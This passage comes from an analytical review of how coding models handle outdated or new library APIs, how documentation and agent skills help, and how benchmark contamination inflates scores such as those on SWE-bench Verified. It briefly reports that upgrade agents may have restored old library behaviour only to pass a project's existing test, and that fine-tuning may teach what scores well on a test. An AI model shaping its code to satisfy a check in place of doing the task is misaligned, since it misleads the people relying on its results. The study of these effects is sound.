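| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 21 | 70 | 3 of 61 | 20 of 22 |
| Grok 4.20 | 59 | 51 | 63 | 7 of 24 | 19 of 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 57 | 42 | 50 | 10 of 30 | 15 of 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52 | 35 | 43 | 9 of 29 | 12 of 13 |
| Llama 3.3 | 35 | 4 | 13 | 0 of 47 | 15 of 31 |

Llama 3.3 scored three times as high on version 2.0 as on version 1.3, although its training cut-off of December 2023 came before both releases. Stored knowledge of the new releases therefore cannot explain the difference. Rasyidi and Faiz offer three possible reasons: that version 1.3 mixes older and newer ways of writing code, that some models saw little of it in training, and that a version number in the prompt is too weak an instruction. They do not consider their scoring method as a possible cause.

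The test program has a separate category, "soft-fail", for code that runs correctly but triggers a deprecation warning. The published totals show that these runs count as failures. Opus 4.7 passed 865 of its 1,350 runs (64.1 per cent) across all nine combinations of requested and installed version. The remaining 485 match the researchers' total for its failures, and 284 of them are deprecation warnings. If those runs counted as passes, its overall rate would be 85 per cent. The same change would raise Sonnet 4.6's rate from 49 to 73 per cent.

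Warnings are most likely in version 1.3. Qiskit's developers deprecated a number of features in the 1.x releases and removed them in version 2.0. A warning can appear even when the programmer has not used any of those features, because the library was still using them itself. In October 2024, shortly before version 1.3 came out, the developers deprecated an attribute called `condition`. In a note reproduced by Coveralls (2024), a service that tracks software tests, they explained that the new warning "gets triggered internally by the transpiler", the part of Qiskit that adapts a program to a particular machine, so they silenced it in their own tests. A September note, also on Coveralls (2024), describes the same problem with `duration` and `unit`. The developers removed all three attributes from Qiskit's instructions in February 2025, in time for version 2.0, according to Coveralls (2025).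 That April, they were still correcting other warnings caused by the library's internal calls, according to another record on Coveralls (2025).

Several of the study's results fit this explanation. Rasyidi and Faiz also tested GPT-5.4 through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. The code it wrote for version 1.3 passed 25 per cent of the time in version 1.3 and 69 per cent of the time in version 2.0. They suggest that it wrote in the newer style whatever the prompt requested. The code it wrote for version 0.43 had similar pass rates, at 29 per cent in version 1.3 and about 66 per cent in version 2.0 (the latter calculated from their averages). Deprecation warnings accounted for 303 of its 630 failures, far more than any other type.

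The type of task matters too. On tasks that run or simulate a quantum program, the 17 models averaged 31.6 per cent for version 0.43, 0.8 per cent for version 1.3 and 18.6 per cent for version 2.0. The version 1.3 average is equivalent to about two successes in 255 attempts. Models of such different ability are unlikely to all do this badly unless something in the set-up was stopping nearly all of them.

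Repairs follow the same pattern. GPT-5.4 repaired all 26 of its failures for version 2.0, but only 1 of 71 for version 1.3. Rewriting a program may not remove a warning that Qiskit itself causes. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are weaker overall, repaired about a third of their failures for version 1.3, perhaps because more of those were real errors, such as importing a module that no longer existed.

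Counting warnings as failures probably explains a large part of the low scores on version 1.3, but the exact share is unknown because the paper does not give the number of warnings in each installed version. It is unlikely to explain all of the low scores, since Llama 3.3's 1,110 failures included 738 import errors and only 88 warnings. Rasyidi and Faiz could measure the effect by counting warned runs as passes, or by repeating the test on version 1.0. They describe that version as having largely the same interface as version 1.3, and IBM Quantum's release notes describe Qiskit 1.0.0 as "virtually free of DeprecationWarnings".

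### What models write when they do not know an API

When an API has changed, models most often give an older form, a real function that does the wrong job, an invented function or a correct guess. *LibEvoBench* gives the most detailed counts, because Cipollone and colleagues could look up every answer in their record of the 29 versions. They counted version errors separately from real but wrong functions and from names that appear in no version.

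According to the study's summary, models mostly confuse real functions and seldom invent them, but the detailed results depend on the task and the model. When filling in PyTorch calls, GPT-5.1 chose a wrong but real function in 15.1 per cent of cases and gave an unknown name in 15.9 per cent. When it had to name a function from its description, the figures were 10.0 and 34.2 per cent. On that task, most of the models invented functions more often than they chose the wrong real one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds, and their wrong answers were slightly more often real functions than unknown names. Surrounding code probably helps a model choose functions that exist, since it contains other calls from the same library.

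Version errors are rare in function names because a model that is unsure tends to use a common function that exists in nearly every version. They are more frequent in parameters. When models wrote out signatures that had changed, about 4 to 14 per cent of the parameters belonged to another version, and 6 to 42 per cent had never appeared in any recorded signature. Some of the latter may still work, because some functions accept parameters that their signatures do not list. In ordinary code, the share from another version was below 3 per cent. Such code rarely needs every parameter of a function, so a model can leave out the ones it is unsure of. A test that requires complete signatures will therefore find more version errors than a user would encounter.

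Correct guesses are harder to identify. Without documentation, the models in *RustEvo²* solved about a third of the tasks on API changes made after their cut-offs. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models worked out what an API does from its name or from similar older APIs. Because libraries follow conventions, someone who has used `torch.linalg.solve` could reasonably guess that a least-squares function would also be in `torch.linalg` and would take the matrix A first.

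But the *RustEvo²* tasks do not name the API, so a model would have to guess the name before it could infer anything from it. A model could also succeed without such inference. A function usually keeps its name when its behaviour or signature changes, and old knowledge may be enough for the task. Stabilised functions were already public in experimental form, so some may have been in the training data. The score of 32.5 per cent probably reflects a mixture of inference, old knowledge that still works and some exposure to the APIs in training.

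### How old knowledge can hide skill

An older method is sometimes a good solution. Liang and colleagues describe a task for which the intended function was `first_chunk_mut`, which gives a program access to the first few elements of a list as a fixed-size array. Rust made the function official in March 2024, shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's April 2024 cut-off. The model instead checked the length itself and converted a pointer, which works but bypasses some of Rust's safety checks. When the researchers told the model about the function, it used the function correctly. A test that requires the new function would mark the first answer as a failure, although the model had understood and solved the problem. That result is fair if the test is meant to measure up-to-date knowledge, but not if it is meant to measure programming ability.

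In other cases the old call stops the program, as in the least-squares example. Showing the model the error gives some idea of how often the old call is the only fault. When Misra and colleagues showed models the result of a sample test and let them try again, GPT-4.1's score on the hidden tests rose from 48.5 to 63.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2 to 68.0. These gains were larger than those from documentation. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a web search rose from 41.7 to 55.3 per cent when it could also run its code. Feedback also helps with ordinary mistakes, so not all of the improvement comes from replacing old calls. Still, the models could solve many of the problems they failed at the first attempt.

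Outdated knowledge can also keep a model from searching for newer information. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch completions, each with the version stated in the prompt, and the model never used the tool. A model that already has an answer, even an outdated one, has no obvious reason to search, especially if the old function still exists and runs.

Models sometimes use the old form of an API even when the prompt includes documentation for the new one. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 older models both a description and the full documentation of 270 API updates, nearly all of them from after the models' cut-offs. When told to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. Across the models, 97 per cent of answers made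 at least some use of a wholly new function, compared with 87 per cent for a modified one. This suggests that missing facts were not the only obstacle, since they should have made the wholly new functions harder to use.

Ashik and colleagues also report that, once a model had adopted a change, its code ran 58 per cent of the time for modified functions and 64 per cent for new ones. Almost all of that difference comes from one model, CodeLlama-13B, and without it both figures are about 63 per cent. The gap in how often models adopted the changes is more reliable, but it has a second possible cause. A modification often concerns a single optional parameter, which a model can leave out and still write a sensible example.

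## Does supplying documentation make up for missing knowledge?

If a model fails on a new API only because it lacks the facts, supplying them should raise its score to the level it reaches on familiar software. If the score stays lower, either the model fails to use the facts or the tasks are harder in some other way. The *RustEvo²* results do not show which, because the tasks from before and after the cut-off were different. A clearer test keeps the tasks the same and changes only the information in the prompt.

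### Building tasks around a model's gaps

*NovelAPIBench* does this for six open-weight models. The researchers built the tasks in four stages:

1. Find new or changed functions. For each of 21 Python libraries, they compared the last release before December 2023 with the latest one. They found 2,600 functions, classes and methods that were new or had a changed signature.
2. Collect the facts about each one in separate parts: its name and parameters, up to three examples of its use, a description of how it works, and its source code.
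3. Write the tasks. GPT-5-mini produced short programs with a gap, each with a description of what the missing code should do. The description does not name the function. When the completed program runs, a monitor checks that it calls the function in the same way as a reference solution.
4. Filter the tasks. The researchers kept a task only if the model under test failed it three times out of three without any of the facts, and if GPT-5-mini solved it at least once in three attempts with all of them.

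For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model with about seven billion weights, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. The 14-billion-weight version had its own set of 1,628 tasks. The table gives pass@1 in per cent. "Signature" here also includes a short explanation of each parameter.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Description of how the function works | 3.2 | 4.4 |
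| Signature | 43.0 | 57.6 |
| Source code | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Examples | 67.2 | 79.7 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 82.9 |
| Everything | 71.4 | 84.2 |

Examples helped all six models more than any other single kind of information. An example contains both the function's name and a working call. The 7B model called the right function in only 14 per cent of its answers when given a description, compared with 88 per cent when given examples.

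Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers made the test. GPT-5-mini was given the examples when it wrote the tasks, so many tasks resemble them. When the researchers replaced the examples with new ones, the 7B model's score with examples alone fell from 67.8 to 61.0 per cent on the tasks they could compare, still well above its 44.5 per cent with signatures.

### Why signatures matter more for changed functions

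Adding the signature to the examples hardly changed the 7B model's score on entirely new functions (68.5 per cent without it and 69.1 with it), but it raised the score from 61.2 to 71.4 per cent on functions whose signature had changed. All six models showed the same pattern.

The likely reason is that an example can be correct without showing what changed. One function in the image-generation library Diffusers used to take two arguments and return a NumPy array. It now has a third, optional parameter, `output_type`, that lets a program request a PyTorch tensor instead. An example that leaves out this parameter still runs, but a model that copies it gets the wrong kind of result. The signature lists the parameter even if no example uses it. With the replacement examples, signatures alone beat examples alone by 8 points on changed functions.

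### What selecting failed tasks does to the scores

The model scored 0.8 per cent without documentation because the researchers kept only tasks that it had just failed. Any model would score close to zero on tasks chosen because it had failed them, so these baselines can't show which model knows more. Three failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a task, since a model that solves it one time in ten will fail three times in a row 73 per cent of the time.

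The filter mattered little for the 7B model. It removed only 184 of 2,329 tasks, so the model would have solved no more than about 8 per cent of the unfiltered set. The requirement that GPT-5-mini could solve each task had a larger effect. It accounts for nearly all of the 475 tasks that the researchers removed next, more than a fifth of those remaining. Some of these were probably faulty, but documentation may not have been enough to solve others. If the 7B model had failed all 475, its score with full information would have been about 56 per cent instead of 71.4.

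The low baseline may also understate what the model could do. Without documentation, the 7B model wrote its own version of the missing function in 78 per cent of its answers to a sample of 348 tasks. Some of these may have worked, but the test counts them all as failures because they do not call the library. The rise from 0.8 to 71.4 per cent therefore shows how well documentation gets a model to use a particular function, rather than whether the model can solve the problem.

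### What is left after full documentation

With all the information in the prompt, the 7B model still failed 28.6 per cent of the tasks. Many of these failures seem to be due to ordinary programming difficulty. The model solved 86.0 per cent of the easy tasks, which need little more than a direct call, but only 44.4 per cent of the hard ones, in which the function is part of a longer program. *NovelAPIBench* has no matching tasks on familiar functions, so it can't show how many of the hard tasks the model would have failed even if it had known the function.

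Some of the failures did come from poor use of the documentation. The researchers gave the 7B model further training on about 1,500 tasks and then tested it on functions that those tasks did not include. Its score with full documentation rose from 71.3 per cent to between 82.8 and 85.3, depending on the training method, while its score without documentation stayed below 3 per cent. The training taught the model to use information better but did not give it the missing facts. It may also have taught the model which kinds of answer score well on the test. With the documentation in the prompt, the model wrote its own version of the function in 6.9 per cent of answers before the training and 0.3 per cent afterwards.

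The models in this study are small and old. The largest has 32 billion weights, and the newest came out in June 2025. Within the Qwen family, moving from 7 to 14 billion weights raised the score with full documentation by about 13 points on shared tasks, while moving from 14 to 32 billion added less than one. Examples ranked above signatures at every size, but the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

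### Why retrieval lags behind

The researchers obtained these scores by putting the right entry in the prompt. When they instead used a search program to find the five closest matches, the 7B model's score when given all kinds of information fell from 71.4 to 51.0 per cent.

Most of the 20-point loss came from failed searches. The program missed the right entry in 23 per cent of tasks, and the model solved only 1.9 per cent of those, compared with 60.1 per cent when it had the entry. This accounts for about 13 points. The other 7 came from tasks where the search succeeded. The model solved 65.3 per cent of these, compared with 74.7 per cent when the prompt contained only the right entry.

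There are two plausible causes. The search program cuts entries into pieces of up to 512 words, so it may return a piece of the right entry that lacks the important part. The prompt also contains pieces about other functions, and the model may copy an example from one of them. The study did not separate the two causes.

*Learning from Execution* (2026) avoided search errors by giving models the correct documentation for private libraries, which they could not have learned from public code. All the models still scored below 60 per cent. One answer called `ndx.average`, which was not in the documentation supplied. NumPy has a function called `average`, so the model may have guessed the name from a library it had learned.

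### Documentation against older knowledge

Such a wrong guess suggests that stored knowledge can interfere with a model's use of new information. Ashik and colleagues designed their test to provoke this conflict. Of its 270 API updates, 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 modified one and 97 added one. Each prompt described an update and asked for example code that used it, so a model that relied on what it had learned earlier would usually answer incorrectly.

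One version of the prompt gave only a short description of the change, such as that SciPy had removed its `histogram` function and that programmers should use NumPy's. Another version added the documentation, with the signature and notes on the parameters. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to label whether each answer had adopted the change at least in part, and its labels matched human ones in 91.4 per cent of 1,000 cases. They then ran the answers that had adopted the change with the exact library version that introduced it.

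With only the description, the 11 models adopted the change in 74.6 per cent of answers on average, and 42.6 per cent of those answers ran. With documentation, the figures rose to 92.9 and 66.4 per cent. The run rates overstate the models' success because they exclude answers that ignored the change. By the researchers' counts, about a third of all answers both adopted the change and ran with only the description, and about 58 per cent did with documentation.

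Asking a model to reason before it wrote the code made little difference. Also asking it to check its finished answer against the documentation, and rewrite it if necessary, helped more. With both instructions, the share of answers that ran, among those that adopted the change, rose from 66.4 per cent to about 74 per cent, a relative improvement of 11 per cent. Larger models were generally better at adopting a change, but their code did not consistently run more often.

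With the best prompt, the models gave 2,970 answers, of which 195 ignored the change and 781 adopted it but failed to run. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures by type, and classed 32 of the 195 as using only the old function and 24 as mixing old and new. The models relied on older knowledge in these 56 answers, which are just under 2 per cent of the total. Another 82 left out the required function or parameter. Older knowledge probably explains some of these too, since they include the `np.unique` answer described earlier.

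Older knowledge may also explain some of the answers that failed to run. About 27 per cent of those had wrong parameters and 16 per cent assumed behaviour that the function does not have. Even if all these mistakes came from older knowledge, the total would be about 16 per cent of all answers, and many probably didn't. GPT-4o mini, for example, called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except that it wrote the rule's name as `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`, which looks like a spelling mistake. Nearly half of the answers that failed to run had errors unrelated to the update.

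The results for deprecated functions are also evidence against a strong conflict. For these functions, the prompt most openly contradicts what the models had learned, yet with documentation they adopted the change in 94.8 per cent of answers, only slightly less often than for new functions. The code in those answers ran 77 per cent of the time, more often than for new or modified functions. Many of the replacements were functions the models had already learned. Modified functions were hardest, and the most common failure was using the right function without applying the change to its parameter. The study included no unchanged functions, so it cannot show how often the same models would have made mistakes when the documentation agreed with what they had learned.

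### Can frontier agents close the gap?

An agent can look for the missing facts itself instead of relying on the prompt. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 203 real upgrades in which a new version of a library had broken a project. The agent received the project as it stood before the upgrade and an instruction to install the new version. It could read the library's documentation but not the project's GitHub pages, which contained the human fix.

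GitHub's Copilot CLI, running GPT-5.5, completed the most upgrades, with 100 (49.3 per cent). OpenAI's Codex with the same model completed 99, and the best agent using Claude Opus 4.8 completed 88. These models are far stronger than those in *NovelAPIBench*, though newer ones have since replaced them.

Reading more documentation was not associated with better results. Copilot CLI consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in 18 of its 203 runs with GPT-5.5, while Codex did so in 97, yet the two performed almost equally well. Both more often inspected the library's code on the machine (Copilot CLI in 151 runs and Codex in 172), which is sensible because the installed code always matches the installed version.

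The agents often failed because their changes were incomplete. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab had changed its identification numbers from one integer type to another. Both agents made the change in one part of the project but left another part converting the numbers back to the old type. Across all the agents tested, incomplete changes appeared in 36.5 per cent of failed runs, more than any other problem.

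A second task looks more like a conflict with old knowledge. The new version of Gremlin, a language for querying databases, stops with an error when a sum exceeds the largest number it can store. Both agents added code to restore the old behaviour, although the upgrade guide lists the change. But the project's existing test still checked for the old result, so the agents may have been trying to pass it.

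Luo and colleagues then gave the agents a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent can load when needed. The instructions were to read the documentation or code for the right version, find every place in the project that the change affected, and test the result. Copilot CLI's total rose from 100 to 115 and Codex's from 99 to 105. The skill covered much more than reading, so we can't credit the gain to documentation alone. The researchers also didn't select upgrades by the models' cut-offs, so their scores are evidence that upgrades are difficult, but not of how much of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge.

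*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. In the study, leading models wrote new libraries for 15 purposes, such as parsing command-line options. Three cheaper models, which could not have seen these libraries in training, then wrote programs with them. They had no internet access but were told to read the documentation. For comparison, they wrote the same programs with established libraries and with no library.

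Programs passed about 86 per cent of tests whether they were written without a library, with an established one or with a new one by Claude Opus 5.5. This is weak evidence of how well agents use a library, because the problems can be solved without one. A better measure is how short and simple the programs were relative to an expert's, on a scale where 100 means at least as simple. They scored 46.3 without a library, 61.5 with an established one and 64.5 with the one by Opus 5.5. Agents that read a new library can evidently use it about as well as an established one. However, in 11 of the 15 cases the new libraries reproduced the main ideas of the established ones, so much of the models' existing knowledge still applied. A library with an unfamiliar design would be a harder test.

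### Does an agent notice that it needs to look?

Agents usually look things up when something signals a change. In the upgrade tasks, the instruction mentioned a new version. In at least 80 per cent of runs with every agent program, GPT-5.5 explicitly considered the possibility that the library had broken the project's code. Agents are less reliable about looking things up without such a signal. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no web searches in the *LibEvoBench* experiment.

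Orlanski and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in GPT-5.6 Luna. When the prompt only asked it to use an established library and write little code, it never opened the library in 24 per cent of trials. When it did search, it looked for function names it already expected, so it missed functions it could not recall. It never saw 36 per cent of the library functions and other named parts that the expert solution used. A prompt that required it to read the documentation reduced this share to 5 per cent. The programs became simpler but passed about as many tests (84.5 per cent, compared with 85.9 before). An agent that does not read the documentation may therefore still produce working code, but write more of it than necessary.

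Failing to look does more harm when the task does require a new API. The company Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites, and tested agents on functions introduced in version 16. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that making documentation available as a skill did not help unless the prompt told the agent to use it, and even then the pass rate reached only 79 per cent. The pass rate was 100 per cent when Vercel put a short index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file the agent receives at the start of every session. A summary of the post, *AGENTS.md Outperforms Skills in Vercel Agent Evals*, gives the pass rate without documentation as 53 per cent and adds that agents left the skill unopened in 56 per cent of cases. On these tasks, the agents could use the documentation well once they had a reason to read it.

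Google had better results with a skill that named its current libraries and linked to their documentation. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 requests for code that uses the Gemini API. Without the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 28 per cent of the time and the two 3.0 models 6.8 per cent. With it, 3.1 Pro reached 96.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less. An answer failed only if it used one of Google's old libraries, so the test measured which library the model chose, not whether its code worked.

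*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined records of real programming sessions and found that 60.5 per cent of agents' interactions with documentation involved files written for or by agents, such as AGENTS.md and the agents' own notes, rather than library documentation. Developers can use those files to point agents to the right version of a library's manual. Next.js (2026) now adds an AGENTS.md to new projects by default. Under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", the file directs agents to read the guide installed with that version before they write any code. The guide comes with the library, so it stays up to date. A separately installed skill may not, and Schmid and McDonald warn that an old one left in a user's project could eventually do more harm than good.

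## How does exposure in training distort a score?

A model scores lower on new software when its training data lacks relevant facts. On older software, its score may be too high if its training data included the fix or text about it.

Exposure can help with a repair task in several ways. The model may reproduce the fix from its training data. It may be unable to reproduce the fix but still identify the file it changed, which saves much of the searching in a large project. Researchers can test for this by asking for the file's path without showing the model the code. Training on release notes may also help the model predict what a later version of the project contains, including the names its developers chose, even if the issue, the fix and the test were not in the training data.

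### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the test. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

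The results, which OpenAI published in February 2026, were that 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow. They required a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the task description did not mention.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

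One example of a test that is too narrow comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagram program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A solution without a function of that name fails, even if it draws the diagrams correctly. An example of a test that is too wide comes from SymPy, where one pull request fixed three problems with the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

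The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faults are most likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of all 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite fault, tests so lenient that they accept bad solutions. An audit of tasks that a model often fails is unlikely to find many of these.

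### A parameter the issue did not name

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI uses a task from Django, the website framework, to explain how this may have happened. Django's formsets let users edit several database records on one page, and the task was to let programmers prevent users from adding new records there. The hidden tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue describing the task does not ask for.

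In its reasoning before answering, GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` and guessed that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1, according to its release notes. The code in the task predates that change, so the model must have learned about the parameter in training.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter, but weaker evidence that it needed to. The original request on Django's issue tracker, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation* (timgraham, 2016), includes the complaint that formsets have no "edit only" view. `edit_only` is the obvious way to write that phrase as a Python name. *GSoC Task 6* (parthvpatil, 2019), a student blog post, had already described a parameter with the same name and purpose. A model that had never seen the fix might have chosen the name too, but it would also have had to add the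 parameter to the right functions, which the developers settled on only during review, as the discussion of the request shows.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the test, so recalling them could have added at most 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Recall may also have helped on tasks that were not faulty, but OpenAI gives no estimate for those.

### What the models could recite

OpenAI then searched more widely for memorised material by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's identification number, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each reply or supply the opening words of the next reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", another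 judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing, and Gemini's is the best. Given the task number for a problem with Django's username check, Gemini produced much of the description and the fix, including the correct file, line numbers and pattern, none of which can be worked out from the number.

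GPT-5.2 received a sentence saying that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It wrote a condition that checks for a missing username or password, as the human fix does, although the sentence does not mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix. GPT-5.2 had memorized the condition but put it a few lines too early, before Django has checked whether the program supplied something else in place of a username, such as an email address. Its version would reject logins that use such a substitute.

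Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix deleted these lines, although OpenAI presents them as code that the fix added. They were already in Astropy's code, so an agent attempting the task could read them. The example shows that the model had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix.

The probing has other limits as a measure of contamination. OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong results. A model may also recite a fix after many leading questions but not recall it during a test, or benefit from having seen a fix that it cannot recite. Even a full count of recited fixes would not show how many points recall added, because the models could have solved some of those tasks anyway. The fix that Gemini recited, for example, only changes the end of one pattern in two places.

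Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview tries to measure the effect of contamination on SWE-bench scores. According to a summary on the hugobowne site, a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, and the researchers removed every task flagged for any of the models they were comparing. At their usual threshold, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the tasks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead was 13.1 points, so recall probably does not explain most of it. But exposure that raised both models' scores equally would not change the lead. The check also looks mainly for reproduced code and comments, and could easily miss a single recalled name such as `edit_only`.

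### How vague tasks reward recall

A test that requires a detail the problem doesn't state can lower a model's score by rejecting a valid solution that the model worked out without having seen the answer, and can raise the score of a model that memorized the detail in training.

Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks require such a detail and the other 418 are fair. One model solves all the fair tasks but none of the faulty ones, and scores 83.6 per cent. A weaker model solves 376 of the fair tasks, or 90 per cent, but has memorised enough from training to pass 50 of the faulty ones. It scores 85.2 per cent and ranks first.

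In practice, models pass many of the faulty tasks. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. Mythos Preview therefore failed about 30 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty ones, it passed more than 50 faulty tasks. It may have recalled the missing details or guessed them from each project's naming conventions. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks nearly impossible. The score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

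OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the test increasingly reflect exposure in training. Its examples show that exposure happened and could have raised scores. But OpenAI has not published measurements of how much recall added to successive models' scores, which it would need to show that exposure accounts for a growing part of the improvement.

### Putting test questions into training data

One way to estimate the effect of exposure is to compare a model's scores on leaked and unleaked tasks. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched for leaks in 83 software tests and found that, on average, 4.8 per cent of the tasks in the Python tests had leaked. StarCoder-7b, an older model, scored 4.9 times as high on leaked tasks as on the rest, measured by pass@1. But the leaked tasks may also have been easier or more common. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by adding a random selection of test items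 to the training data and leaving out the rest, or by training otherwise similar models with and without the test items.

An early experiment, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), found that repeating test items in the training data raised scores up to a point, after which more copies could lower them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effects of repetition and model size more systematically. They trained small models on text that included questions from seven multiple-choice tests. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly:

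| Model size (weights) | Not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by more than 15. With 144 copies, all four models answered almost every question.

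A model needs to memorize much less to choose an answer from a list than to write one out. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. Up to 10 copies made little difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. By contrast, Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-weight model gained 11 points on multiple-choice questions from only four copies. The largest model in the MATH study was similar, with 344 million weights and about as much training text per weight.

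The models' gains on MATH came from reciting solutions they had seen in training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none, however many copies of the originals they had seen. Solutions were also harder to recite when they were longer or when the researchers made the models choose words more randomly. At 1,000 copies, a moderate increase in randomness cut the score to about a fortieth of what it had been.

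Fixes in SWE-bench Verified are short, which should make them easier to recite. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found an average of about 17 changed lines in a sample of them. The fixes may also appear many times in the training data, since every later copy of Django contains its earlier fixes unless someone has rewritten that code. These points make exposure more likely to matter, but they don't show how often a model recalls the fixes.

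### Does later training remove the effect?

Further training on other text weakens the effect of exposure. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of test questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and its scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared.

A later paper, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), spread test questions throughout the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, using about seven times as much text per weight as the experiments in the table. Four copies raised the score by only about 1 point and 144 copies by 19 points, compared with 15 and 43 points for the similar-sized model in the table. Developers now train many models on even more text per weight, so a few early copies of a test may have little visible effect.

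Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained two versions of each of four small models on 25 billion more tokens. For one version, the first two billion tokens included five copies of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The other version's data included neither test. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at first, but by the end of this training they were about the same as the clean models'. Post-training can bring some of the effect back.

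The researchers then post-trained both versions on practice problems that did not include the test items. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and is rewarded for good answers. In nearly all the comparisons they report, the contaminated model moved ahead by more than 2 points, and in one case by about 4. It had apparently kept information that did not show up in its earlier scores.

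These differences are small. MBPP has 500 test problems, so the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two scores near 50 per cent is about 6 points if the results are independent. The researchers also did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. The similar pattern across models and tests is stronger evidence than any single result.

The type of post-training also seems to matter. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on two related tests that had not leaked, which suggests that they learned something more general. But one of the related tests consists of altered GSM8K problems, so part of that advantage could have come from the leaked answers. The other, HumanEval, contains separate programming problems, so it is better evidence of general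 learning.

Exposure during post-training can have a much larger effect, because little training follows it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on ordinary examples mixed with three copies of six tests. It scored 10.8 points higher on those tests than the same model fine-tuned on a similar number of ordinary examples alone. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, scored higher still on average. A contaminated model and a better-trained one can therefore have similar scores.

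### Recalling a fact and learning from practice

Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost their advantage when the wording changed, but a short fact learned in training can still help a model after rewording. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small tasks in Python and the database language SQL. Each came with a code name and four possible values to insert into a program. The correct value depended on a private list, so a model could not work it out from programming skill.

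For each of two models and each language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the correct values for half of the tasks and the other on the correct values for the rest. Singh could therefore compare results on the same task with and without exposure, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison.

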